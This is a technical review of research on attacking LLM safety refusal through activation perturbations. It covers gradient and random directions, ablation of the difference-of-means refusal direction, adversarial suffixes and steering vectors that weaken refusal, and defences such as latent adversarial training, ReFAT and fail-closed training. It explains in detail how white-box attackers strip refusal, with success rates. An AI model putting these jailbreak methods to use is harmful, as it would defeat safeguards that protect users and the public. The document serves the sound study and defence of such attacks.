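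The published formula for the gradient method adds the sign of the gradient to the activation, which would raise the loss on the agreeing reply and make that reply less likely. A step meant to produce agreement should subtract it. This may be a misprint, but the direction of the step affects how to read a second experiment, in which Gu and colleagues used a refusal as the target text. The best-layer rate was then 49% for the Llama chat model and 28% for Qwen. If the actual program subtracted the gradient, these perturbations pushed the models towards refusing, and Llama still answered nearly half the requests. That would mean a perturbation equal in length to the activation can stop a model from refusing even when it points towards refusal.

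### How counting any success hides the difference

The any-layer rates for the Llama chat model, 96% for random directions and 99% for gradient directions, are compatible with a large difference between the two at individual layers. The model has 32 layers, so each request gets 32 tries. If a random perturbation worked at each layer independently with probability 10%, at least one try would succeed for 97% of requests. The real tries were not independent, because a request that was vulnerable at one layer was usually vulnerable at many others. The per-layer rates for random directions must therefore have been higher than 10%, but they could still have been far below those for gradient directions.

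Random perturbations can also reach a 100% success rate with repeated tries. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey (2026) added independent Gaussian noise to the embeddings of harmful requests and kept trying until an attempt worked. All six open-weight models eventually gave an unsafe reply to every request in JailbreakBench, and the first success on a new request typically came within a minute. If unlimited random tries succeed on every request, a gradient attack cannot have a higher success rate, even if it needs smaller perturbations or fewer tries.

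Judging errors accumulate in the same way. The language model that judged replies for Gu and colleagues agreed with human raters on 79 of 100 replies. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, independently at each layer, testing 32 layers would produce at least one apparent success on 81% of requests even if every reply were safe.

The any-layer count also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Gu and colleagues report that random perturbations strengthen token attacks, because a token attack alone succeeded on 14% of requests for the Llama chat model and the two combined succeeded on 93%. But the combined rate counts success at any layer, and by that count random perturbations alone succeeded on 92% to 98% of requests. On the three-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the combination succeeded less often than random perturbations alone, 86% against 94%.

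Best-layer rates are more informative, but the layer is still chosen after seeing the results. A researcher could avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of requests and measuring the rate on another. The preprint of *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes successful attacks as concentrated in particular "fragile layers". The 2026 version instead concludes that the most vulnerable layer differs between models and can change after further training.

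### Comparing the scores with other tests

The random rates are much higher than the 4.6% average that Korznikov and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B. They used perturbations with a relative size of 0.75 instead of 1, at one fixed layer instead of the best of 32. The requests and the perturbed tokens also differed. Both judges counted nonsense as safe, so the gap does not come from how they scored nonsense.

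The response rates without perturbation also differ. The models that Korznikov and colleagues tested answered none of the requests, whereas the Llama chat model in the newer study apparently answered 18%. The judge probably misclassified some of those responses, and such errors would raise the perturbed rates too. They matter less when comparing random and gradient directions, because the same judge scored both.

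*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* also shows why a success rate should be compared with a baseline. It perturbed the activations of RWKV-6, a language model that doesn't use attention, under a prompt that already made the model answer 47.5% of harmful requests. Perturbations four times as long as the residual stream's activations left the rate at exactly 47.5%, whether they were along the refusal direction or, as a control, a random one. Without the baseline, that rate would look like the result of a strong attack. The study also screened replies for coherence.

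*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* studies token attacks and uses separate thresholds to score whether a reply avoids refusing and whether it is harmful. Further search with one gradient-guided attack could produce more non-refusals, but the share of them that were highly harmful stayed almost constant on all but one model. Activation experiments that report only one combined rate cannot distinguish a drop in refusals from an increase in the harmfulness of the replies.

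### Why full-length steps cannot show the shortest distance

At a relative size of 1, a gradient direction worked about twice as often as a random one on the Llama chat model, but the difference in the length each needs to work could be much larger. If we exclude the 18% of requests that Llama answered without any perturbation, the random success rate falls from 41% to about 28%. Under the flat-boundary model, that rate would put the boundary at a distance of roughly 1% of the activation's length, so an ideal gradient step could be 100 times shorter than the one in the test.

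The flat-boundary model also predicts that a gradient step 100 times longer than necessary would always succeed, but the step failed on 18 of the 100 requests. A single step of that length goes far beyond the region where the gradient is accurate. It may also have turned some replies into nonsense, which the judge counts as safe. A shorter step, or several shorter steps with the gradient recomputed before each, might have succeeded more often.

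Gu and colleagues also compared slopes directly, by moving an activation along a gradient direction and along a random one and measuring how quickly the model's original reply became less likely. The slope was about 2.4 times as steep along the gradient direction, whereas a small step should give a factor of 64. The comparison doesn't test that factor, because they took the slopes at the lowest point of the plotted surface, where slopes are small in every direction, and the gradient came from the loss on a different reply.

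To find the smallest perturbation that defeats refusal, a researcher would run a many-step gradient search for each request under a size limit, lowering the limit until the search failed. The next step would be to find the length at which 1% of random perturbations defeat refusal on the same request, at the same layer and tokens, and divide it by the length of the smallest successful perturbation from the search. For a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions, this ratio should be about 28. A much larger ratio would mean that random tests make refusal look safer than the flat-boundary model implies. Fawzi and colleagues measured such ratios for image classifiers in 2015, but none of the gradient studies of language models described here measured them for refusal.

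## Perturbations along the refusal direction

An attacker with white-box access often doesn't need gradients. If a model's activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests, the attacker can average the activations for each kind and subtract one average from the other. Perturbing activations along the resulting direction can switch refusal off or on. Finding the direction takes only forward passes over a few hundred requests, and it then works on new requests, whereas a gradient search usually has to be repeated for each one.

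### From two averages to a direction

To find the refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the activation at one layer and one token position. If μ is the mean activation for the harmful requests and ν is the mean for the harmless ones, then

r = μ − ν

Averaging cancels most of the variation between individual requests, such as wording, and keeps what separates the two groups. The length of r is the distance between the two means, so adding r to a harmless request's activation moves it as far as a typical harmful request lies from a typical harmless one. The two standard edits are adding r to an activation and removing the activation's component along r̂, the unit vector in the direction of r.

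Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the component x·r̂ exceeds some threshold. Harmful requests then lie above the threshold and harmless ones below it. Adding r lifts a harmless request over the threshold, and removing the component sets it to zero, which is below any positive threshold. This is the flat-boundary model with r̂ perpendicular to the boundary. Real models may not match it. The two sets of requests may differ in subject matter as well as harmfulness, and the line between their averages may not be the shortest path across the boundary.

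### Both tests in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tried both edits on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 requests of each kind to compute a candidate direction at each layer and token position between the request and the reply. They then kept the candidate that best removed and induced refusal on a separate set of requests. The method therefore searches a short list of candidates instead of a space with thousands of dimensions.

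The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction at every layer and token, refusal rates fell and the models produced harmful replies. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

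Removing the direction changed little else. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the edit and 79.8% after it. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, whose questions cover misinformation and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse.

A permanent version of the edit worked less consistently across models. After the edit, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of 159 harmful requests when it received its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and 74.8% without one. Llama 2 70B complied with 4.4% with its default system prompt and 62.9% without one. Llama 2's prompt contains safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues found that its content alone does not explain the difference. Some models can apparently still refuse through another mechanism after the edit removes the direction.

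Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, not a careful study of the best way to find a refusal direction. They also note that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Chosen text moves the same component

An attacker who can only change the input may produce a similar shift. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string found by search that stops a model from refusing when the string is appended to a harmful request. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. For each version, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

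The similarity was high for the unchanged requests and stayed high with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. With that suffix, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The adversarial suffix thus differed from random suffixes in much the same way as chosen vectors differ from random ones, although this experiment tested only one adversarial suffix on one small model.

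Zou and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness along one direction at the tokens of the request and refusal along another at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, a model can still represent a request as harmful while the refusal signal disappears.

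### Removing a random direction is a weak control

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* repeated the removal test on an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate on 256 harmful requests from 94.9% to 17.3%, with no detectable change in scores on four tests of general ability. The separate experiment with a random control, described earlier for 150 requests, showed the same contrast on a second set of 100. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 92% to 19%, while removing a random direction perpendicular to it left the rate at 92%. The study used only one random direction and, by its own account, would need several to support conclusions about random directions in general.

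This control shows that not every direction breaks refusal when deleted throughout the model. It is much weaker evidence about random perturbations of a given size, because deleting a random direction and deleting the refusal direction produce changes that differ in length as well as direction. In this model, with d = 4,096 dimensions, removing a random direction typically changes an activation by only 1/√d, or 1.6%, of its length. Researchers choose the refusal direction because harmful requests have a large component along it. If the cosine similarity between an activation and the refusal direction were 0.3, for example, removing that direction would change the activation by 30% of its length, about 19 times as much as the random edit. Deleting a direction perpendicular to r̂ also leaves the component along r̂ unchanged.

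A fairer control would add to each activation a random vector of length |x·r̂|, the same length as the component deleted when the refusal direction is removed. If the model still refused after that edit too, the difference between the two edits' effects would have to come from their direction.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) used random directions in a similar way. In four models, removing the refusal direction from only 28% to 48% of the attention and multilayer perceptron outputs below a chosen layer kept at least 88% of the full effect. Most of the effect remained when they also confined the edit to about half of the dimensions. Randomly rotated directions had almost no effect under the same restriction, which they take as confirmation that the refusal direction favours particular dimensions.

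The random comparison doesn't support that conclusion well. A randomly rotated direction is a random direction, and removing one does very little with or without the restriction. Concentration in half of the dimensions is also not unusual. In a random vector with normally distributed components, the largest 55% of components hold about 95% of the squared length. For the refusal directions, the share of components needed was between 51% and 54%.

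### Random directions are not always harmless

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* found much larger effects from random controls. The study took the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B and mapped it with a rotation into models that process text partly or wholly without attention. It then suppressed either this direction or a random one and measured how many harmful requests the models answered.

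| Model and place of the edit | No edit | Refusal direction suppressed | Random direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba part | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In RWKV-6, suppressing random directions led to harmful answers to 32.3% of requests, according to a judge that read whole replies. A search for refusal phrases near the start of each reply gave a rate of only 0.7%, because many replies opened with an apology and then complied or fell into repetition. Other reports that random directions do nothing could therefore underestimate their effect if they rely on opening phrases.

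The same study also compared refusal and random directions at equal length in the RWKV-6 experiment with the 47.5% baseline, using 40 requests and vectors meant to push the model back towards refusing. Each layer of RWKV-6 has two parts, time-mix and channel-mix, that add their outputs to the residual stream. The study perturbed these outputs by a quarter of their typical length. At the time-mix output, the refusal direction lowered the rate of harmful answers to 17.5%, while a random direction raised it to 82.5%, and nearly all the replies remained coherent. At the channel-mix output, both directions lowered the rate, the refusal direction to 7.5% and the random direction to 15.0%.

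These results show that the effect of a perturbation of fixed size depends on its direction, and that a random direction can also have a large effect. They include only one random direction at each place, so they cannot show how common such large effects are.

The study found that steering in the residual stream had no effect, even at four times the length of the activations, and interprets this as a sign that the residual stream is an ineffective place to steer the model. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because any vector added to the output of either part is also added to the residual stream. The typical time-mix output was 27 units long and the residual stream 519, so a push of about 7 units to the time-mix output had a strong effect, while a push of about 2,000 units to the nearby residual stream had none. An error that kept the larger push from reaching later layers would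 produce the same pattern. In Falcon-Mamba, the study found that the same vector, at the same absolute length, worked equally well in both places.

In *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, Chia and Pan (2025) computed a vector from the difference between the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on successful and failed jailbreak prompts. As a control, they shuffled the vector's components, which changes its direction but keeps its length and set of values. The original vector significantly increased harmful replies on nine prompts, and the shuffled vector did so on none of them.

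This comparison favours the original vector in two ways. Chia and Pan started with 99 prompts on which the original had already worked twice, then ran the shuffled vector only on the nine where the original worked best. They also compared five replies under the original vector with ten unperturbed ones, but five under the shuffled vector with only five unperturbed ones. If none of the unperturbed replies were harmful, three harmful replies out of five would be statistically significant for the original vector, but the shuffled vector would need four.

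### How short a push can be

The gradient experiments did not show how small an effective perturbation can be. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* gives some evidence, although its perturbations push towards refusal instead of away from it. With a jailbreak prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered 27.5% of 40 harmful requests. A push of relative size 0.02 along the refusal direction lowered the rate to 12.5%, and one of 0.05 lowered it to 7.5%, with every reply coherent. At 0.1, more than a quarter of the replies were incoherent.

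These sizes are close to the boundary distances of 1.3% to 2.9% that the flat-boundary model suggested for the same language model. Under the flat-boundary model, a random perturbation of relative size 2% would almost never move a request across a boundary 1.3% away. The agreement is only suggestive, because the jailbreak prompt may have left many activations unusually close to the boundary, the push lasted for the whole reply, and only six of 40 responses changed. Nobody has yet shown in this setting that an equally small push in the opposite direction makes the language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

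### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is often enough to stop refusal, but the model may have other such directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used a gradient search to look for them. The search rewarded a direction if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones, and penalised it if removal changed the replies to harmless requests.

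When Wollschläger and colleagues subtracted vectors of equal length, the directions found by this search defeated refusal more often on average than the difference of means. Removing these directions also lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less than removing the difference of means. The difference of means is therefore effective but generally not the worst case.

They then searched for whole cones of directions. Given perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to bₙ, the cone contains every combination

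λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. A cone counts as a refusal cone if every direction inside it controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone they found and identified cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, although larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones did.

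Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers. Removing one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers take the edited activation as input, so the component can change there. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, representational independence. Two directions have it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer.

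Several directions approximately met this standard. Each was more effective than random vectors, though the ones found later were weaker. Removing several of them together from Gemma 2 2B suppressed refusal more often than removing any single one, and removing four together worked better than removing the difference-of-means direction.

Gradient search may find directions that work when injected but play no part in the model's normal behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by searching for adversarial suffixes that suppress one of their independent directions. They found suffixes that did so, and these defeated refusal on 36% of requests, so input text can affect at least that direction. The results may also not be fully distinct, because every search targeted replies generated with the help of the difference-of-means direction.

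Other studies lie between these positions. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, cite a finding by Pan and colleagues that several directions jointly control safety behaviour, with one dominant. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. The directions differed, yet steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, with category-specific features that mainly affect the style of the refusal.

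Results from the 320-billion-parameter model are consistent with one dominant refusal direction alongside other mechanisms. With that direction removed, the model still refused 62% of requests about violence and 50% of those about sexual content, but only 15% of those about illegal goods. Removing subspaces of up to 12 dimensions, fitted to the most resistant categories, still left refusal rates of 20% to 47%, so either the subspaces missed some relevant directions or part of this refusal is not linear.

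The number of refusal directions makes only a modest difference for random perturbations. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has about 3.5% of its length in a chosen five-dimensional subspace, compared with 1.6% along a single direction. If a model had five perpendicular flat boundaries at the same distance instead of one, a small random failure rate would rise about fivefold. The number of directions matters more to a defender who protects only one of them, because an attacker could use another.

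### Benign steering vectors that weaken refusal

Developers also add vectors for ordinary purposes, and some of these vectors happen to point partly against refusal. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Xiong, He and colleagues tested two kinds of vector on 400 harmful requests. One kind, which made models more willing to answer harmless questions, raised Llama 3 8B's rate of compliance with the harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. This is unsurprising because they built the vector by contrasting compliant replies with refusals, so it is close to a reversed refusal direction.

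The other vector made models write in JSON, a data format with no obvious connection to safety. It raised the rate for Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. Some of that increase could come from the disturbance alone, since random vectors can also produce rates of a few percent. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the output most in the first few tokens of a reply, where a model usually begins to refuse or comply.

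*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested whether a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts how much it helps jailbreaks succeed. It steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, combined with a jailbreak prompt. For each vector, it compared the cosine similarity to the refusal direction with how quickly the attack success rate rose with the vector's strength. Similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

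Even a small overlap with the refusal direction could have a large effect. For Qwen2.5 32B, the fitted line implies that a cosine similarity of −0.1 adds about 19 percentage points to the success rate for each unit of steering strength. A random vector in that model's 5,120 dimensions typically has a similarity of 0.014, positive or negative. If the same line applied to random vectors of similar length, they would typically change the rate by less than three points per unit of strength.

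### Why overlap is not the whole explanation

Removing the component along the refusal direction from these steering vectors reduced the change in attack success by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. The paper suggests that the corrected vector may still overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. Either would explain how similarity to the refusal direction can predict the change in attack success well without accounting for most of it.

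Li and Kasneci found the same shortfall, then searched for a better direction to remove. They optimised for refusals of harmful requests while limiting false refusals and changes to the intended effect of steering. The table gives average attack success rates across several steering vectors and attacks.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
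| Steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering, with the refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steering, with the learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13% of the increase in Qwen2.5 7B, 45% in Qwen2.5 14B and 15% in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the learned direction undid most or all of the increase in every model, so changing a single component of the vector can avoid most of the damage.

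Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. But in both Qwen models, the learned correction lowered attack success below the rate without steering, so it did more than remove a harmful component. Because the optimisation rewards any increase in refusal, the corrected vector may strengthen refusal in a new way rather than just stop weakening it. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by adding only the removed component, at its original length, to an unsteered model and checking whether it reproduces the damage.

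## Training models against perturbations

Correcting a steering vector makes only that vector safer, and an attacker can use another. A developer can instead train the model to resist harmful perturbations. In latent adversarial training, a program searches for perturbations that make the model misbehave, then adjusts the weights so the model behaves well despite them.

### A search inside a training loop

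To describe the method, we divide the model at one layer. The lower part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the upper part, g, turns the activations into a reply. If y is the desired reply, θ stands for the weights and L is the loss on y, the objective is

min_θ Σᵢ max_δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The program alternates between the maximum and the minimum. It first holds the weights fixed and, for each example, uses gradients to search for a perturbation δ, within the size limit ε, that raises the loss. It then holds the perturbations fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. It searches again for the next batch because the new weights may be vulnerable to different perturbations.

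This is the untargeted form, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied to image and language models. The search only has to make the desired reply less likely, so a perturbation that produces gibberish can score as well as one that produces a harmful answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted form, in which the search aims for a particular harmful reply ỹ. For jailbreaks, it minimises

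−log P(ỹ) − log(1 − P(y))

where y is a refusal and both probabilities come from the perturbed model. The weight update minimises the same expression with y and ỹ exchanged.

A model could satisfy this objective by refusing everything, so Sheshadri and colleagues added a loss on ordinary requests, computed without perturbations. This loss either trained the model on good replies or penalised any change from the original model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. The penalty generally worked better. They searched for perturbations at four evenly spaced layers, only at the tokens of the request, and limited the perturbation's length separately at each layer.

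Neither paper gives a bound that we can compare with the relative sizes in earlier experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their bound, ε, by trying several values. In one comparison of layers, Casper and colleagues set ε to a fixed share of the activations' length but did not state the share. They also describe the perturbation size as hard to interpret or to choose on principle. The lack of a comparable bound is a serious gap because it makes the worst-case distance after training hard to determine.

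### Early tests on backdoors, jailbreaks and unlearning

Casper and colleagues wanted to fix failures that developers cannot find by searching over inputs, such as backdoors, rather than to protect models from people who can change activations. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that a secret trigger sets off. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot train on it, but a perturbation might produce the same activations as the trigger.

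In one study, researchers planted backdoors in an image classifier, a text classifier and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then trained each model further on clean data under perturbations. For images, perturbing a hidden layer gave better trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness than perturbing the input. For text classification, perturbing a hidden layer was only about 1% better than perturbing the embeddings, by their measure of the trade-off. On Llama 2, hidden-layer perturbations removed backdoors better than embedding perturbations with one dataset and worse with another, and some runs of each method made a backdoor stronger. They did not test jailbreaks.

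Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B against targeted perturbations. The table shows how often each attack succeeded before training, after ordinary refusal training, and after refusal training with perturbations to both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
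| Request rewritten repeatedly by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Reply started with an agreeing opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-guided token search, two versions | 15.1% and 19.7% | 1.0% and 3.9% | 0% and 0.9% |
| Token search combined with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The comparison cannot separate the effect of the hidden-layer perturbations from that of the embedding perturbations. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. The rewriting attack's success rate on the original model was 8.9% with the first judge and 54.0% with another, and a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the replies the first judge flagged were false alarms. Differences between columns are therefore more informative than any single rate.

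Training with perturbations took nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training alone. R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on adversarial suffixes found by token search, took 6,558 times as many. Llama 3 lost a modest amount of ability, with its MMLU score falling from 63.8% to 61.3%. It lost less when Sheshadri and colleagues used untargeted perturbations instead of targeted ones. The resulting model was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, but much less robust against one of the token searches and against attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply.

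They also tried to remove backdoors from five models whose triggers they treated as unknown, and scored the replies with a reward model that gives safer replies higher scores. In four of the models, replies to prompts containing the trigger scored between −12.9 and −4.6 before training. Preference training without perturbations raised these scores to between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding perturbations raised them to between 0 and 2.8. The same models scored about 4 without the trigger, so some of its effect remained.

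One unlearning test measured how much a version of Llama 2 7B still revealed about Harry Potter after training to forget the books. With a summary of the books in the prompt, the original model had a familiarity score of 0.575. Unlearning lowered the score to 0.116, and unlearning with perturbations lowered it to 0.039. In a separate test on hazardous biology, Zephyr 7B scored 62.5% before unlearning. One unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and the same method with perturbations reduced it to 26.9%. Random guessing would score 25%.

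### Text attacks and activation attacks on the trained models

Newer papers use latent adversarial training as a baseline, and it defends well against text attacks. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested it on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Six text attacks succeeded on average 28.4% of the time on the original models and 2.1% of the time after latent adversarial training. With their own method, the average was 1.6%, but the difference between the two methods was just short of statistical significance.

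*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares latent adversarial training with a defence that adjusts selected sparse autoencoder features while the model runs. Latent adversarial training reached a higher maximum safety on three of four models. On Llama 3.1 8B the two were about equally safe, but latent adversarial training reduced general ability more. Its balance between safety and ability is also fixed once training ends, whereas an operator can adjust the strength of the feature edits.

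The method did much worse when the attacker removed the refusal direction from the activations. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) tested the version of Llama 3 8B that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. Removing the direction succeeded on 45.0% of harmful requests, compared with 53.3% for the original model. Coalson and Hong found a larger drop on Llama 3 8B, from 92.0% to 51.5%. A model trained against perturbations can therefore resist nearly every text attack in a test and still be vulnerable to a simple change in its activations.

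The model may have failed partly because the attack differed from the perturbations used in training. The training search perturbed four layers at the tokens of the request, while the attack changes every layer and continues through the reply. The component along the refusal direction may also have been longer than the training bound allowed. Because the bound is not given as a relative size, we cannot tell whether the model failed against perturbations of a kind it should have learned to resist or against longer ones.

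### Removing the refusal direction during training

Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the activations of some harmful requests instead of running the inner search, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Recomputing it needs only forward passes, which avoids the gradient steps that make latent adversarial training compute-intensive.

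The table compares attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, averaged over three judges. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes relative to ordinary refusal training.

| Defence | No attack | Token search | Rewriting by another model | Refusal direction removed | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | none |
| Refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
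| Latent adversarial training | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

Removing the refusal direction barely affected the model trained with ReFAT. Many of its replies under this attack opened in a friendly, compliant tone and then declined the request. ReFAT also lowered the attack's success rate from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma 7B.

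The justification for replacing the search is weaker than these results. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation. As evidence, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length and ranked all 100 by their effect on the model's preference for refusing. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

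In thousands of dimensions, a vector can do more damage than all 99 random vectors and still be far from the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors typically has a component of only about 0.04 along the most damaging direction. For small perturbations, a vector with a component of 0.1 would beat all 99 almost every time, but it would be only a tenth as effective as the worst case. The published formula also adds the refusal direction, which should strengthen refusal, instead of subtracting it. This may be a misprint. A proper test of the claim would compare the refusal direction with the result of a many-step gradient search at the same length.

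A better-controlled result supports the narrower claim that text attacks often work by suppressing the refusal direction. Coalson and Hong studied a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received extra refusal training but still answered 82% of harmful requests when a text attack disguised them. The attack reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that component lowered the attack's success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. However, this comparison only tests ways to restore refusal, not ways to defeat it.

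### Building several refusal directions

If one direction largely controls refusal, an attacker who removes it defeats the model's safety training. Coalson and Hong call such a model fail-open and propose a fail-closed alternative, in which several mechanisms can each produce a refusal when others fail. Their training procedure has ten rounds. In each round, a gradient search finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model and adds it to a list. The program then removes every direction on the list from the activations of harmful requests,

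x′ = x − QQᵀx

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions. It trains the model to refuse under this edit, which forces refusal to depend on something else. On harmless requests, it makes no edit and keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised the harmful compliance rate from 0% to only 1%. As a control, Coalson and Hong ran the same procedure but removed only the latest direction in each round. The resulting model also acquired several directions that could induce refusal, but removing all ten raised its compliance rate to 97%. Having several refusal directions therefore does not make a model robust to their removal unless it has learned to refuse without the others.

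However, the ten directions are not ten working mechanisms. On harmful requests, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with each of the first five directions and about zero with the rest. Removing the last five is therefore a weak test, because it barely changes the activations. Removing the first five takes out a component roughly 17% as long as the activation, averaged over layers. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse through nonlinear operations that no single direction captures.

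They also compared defences under the removal of one direction at a time. Each cell below gives two success rates, the first for the mean-difference direction and the second for a direction found by gradient search. DeepRefusal, a defence similar to ReFAT, removes the mean-difference direction at random layers and tokens during training.

| Model | No defence | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed training |
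|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% / 63.5% | 7.0% / 3.0% | 1.0% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% / 93.0% | 51.5% / 23.5% | 16.0% / 37.5% | 0% / 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% / 93.0% | 56.5% / 37.0% | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% / 44.0% | 0% / 0.5% | 9.0% / 6.5% | 0% / 0% |

On Gemma 2 2B, DeepRefusal stopped every attack along the mean-difference direction, but a direction found by gradient search succeeded on 22% of requests. On Llama 3 8B, the gradient-found direction succeeded more than twice as often as the mean-difference direction. Training against one known direction can thus leave a model vulnerable to nearby directions.

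Fail-closed training did best overall, but gradient search still found a single direction whose removal succeeded on 17% of requests to Llama 3 8B. Removing all ten training directions together succeeded on 1%. A developer who tested only the training directions would have missed this direction.

Removing the direction found by gradient search was often a less effective attack against models trained with latent adversarial training than removing the mean-difference direction. The gap was 28 percentage points on Llama 3 8B. Gradient search therefore does not reliably find the worst case, even among edits that remove only one direction.

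### Whether training on random noise protects against chosen perturbations

The defences so far train on perturbations chosen to cause failure. Random noise would be cheaper, since it requires neither a gradient search nor a refusal direction. If we add a curvature term to the earlier approximation of the loss near an activation h, it becomes

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

where g is again the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Over random perturbations of length ε, the gradient term averages to zero. This leaves an average change of ε²tr(H)/2d, where tr(H)/d is the curvature averaged over all directions.

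Training on small random noise therefore does little to reduce the slope that an attacker would follow. It reduces the average curvature over all d directions, in which a single dangerous direction has a weight of only 1/d. Larger noise can provide a stronger training signal because it sometimes crosses the boundary and causes failures, but once random perturbations stop crossing the boundary, training does little to move it farther away.

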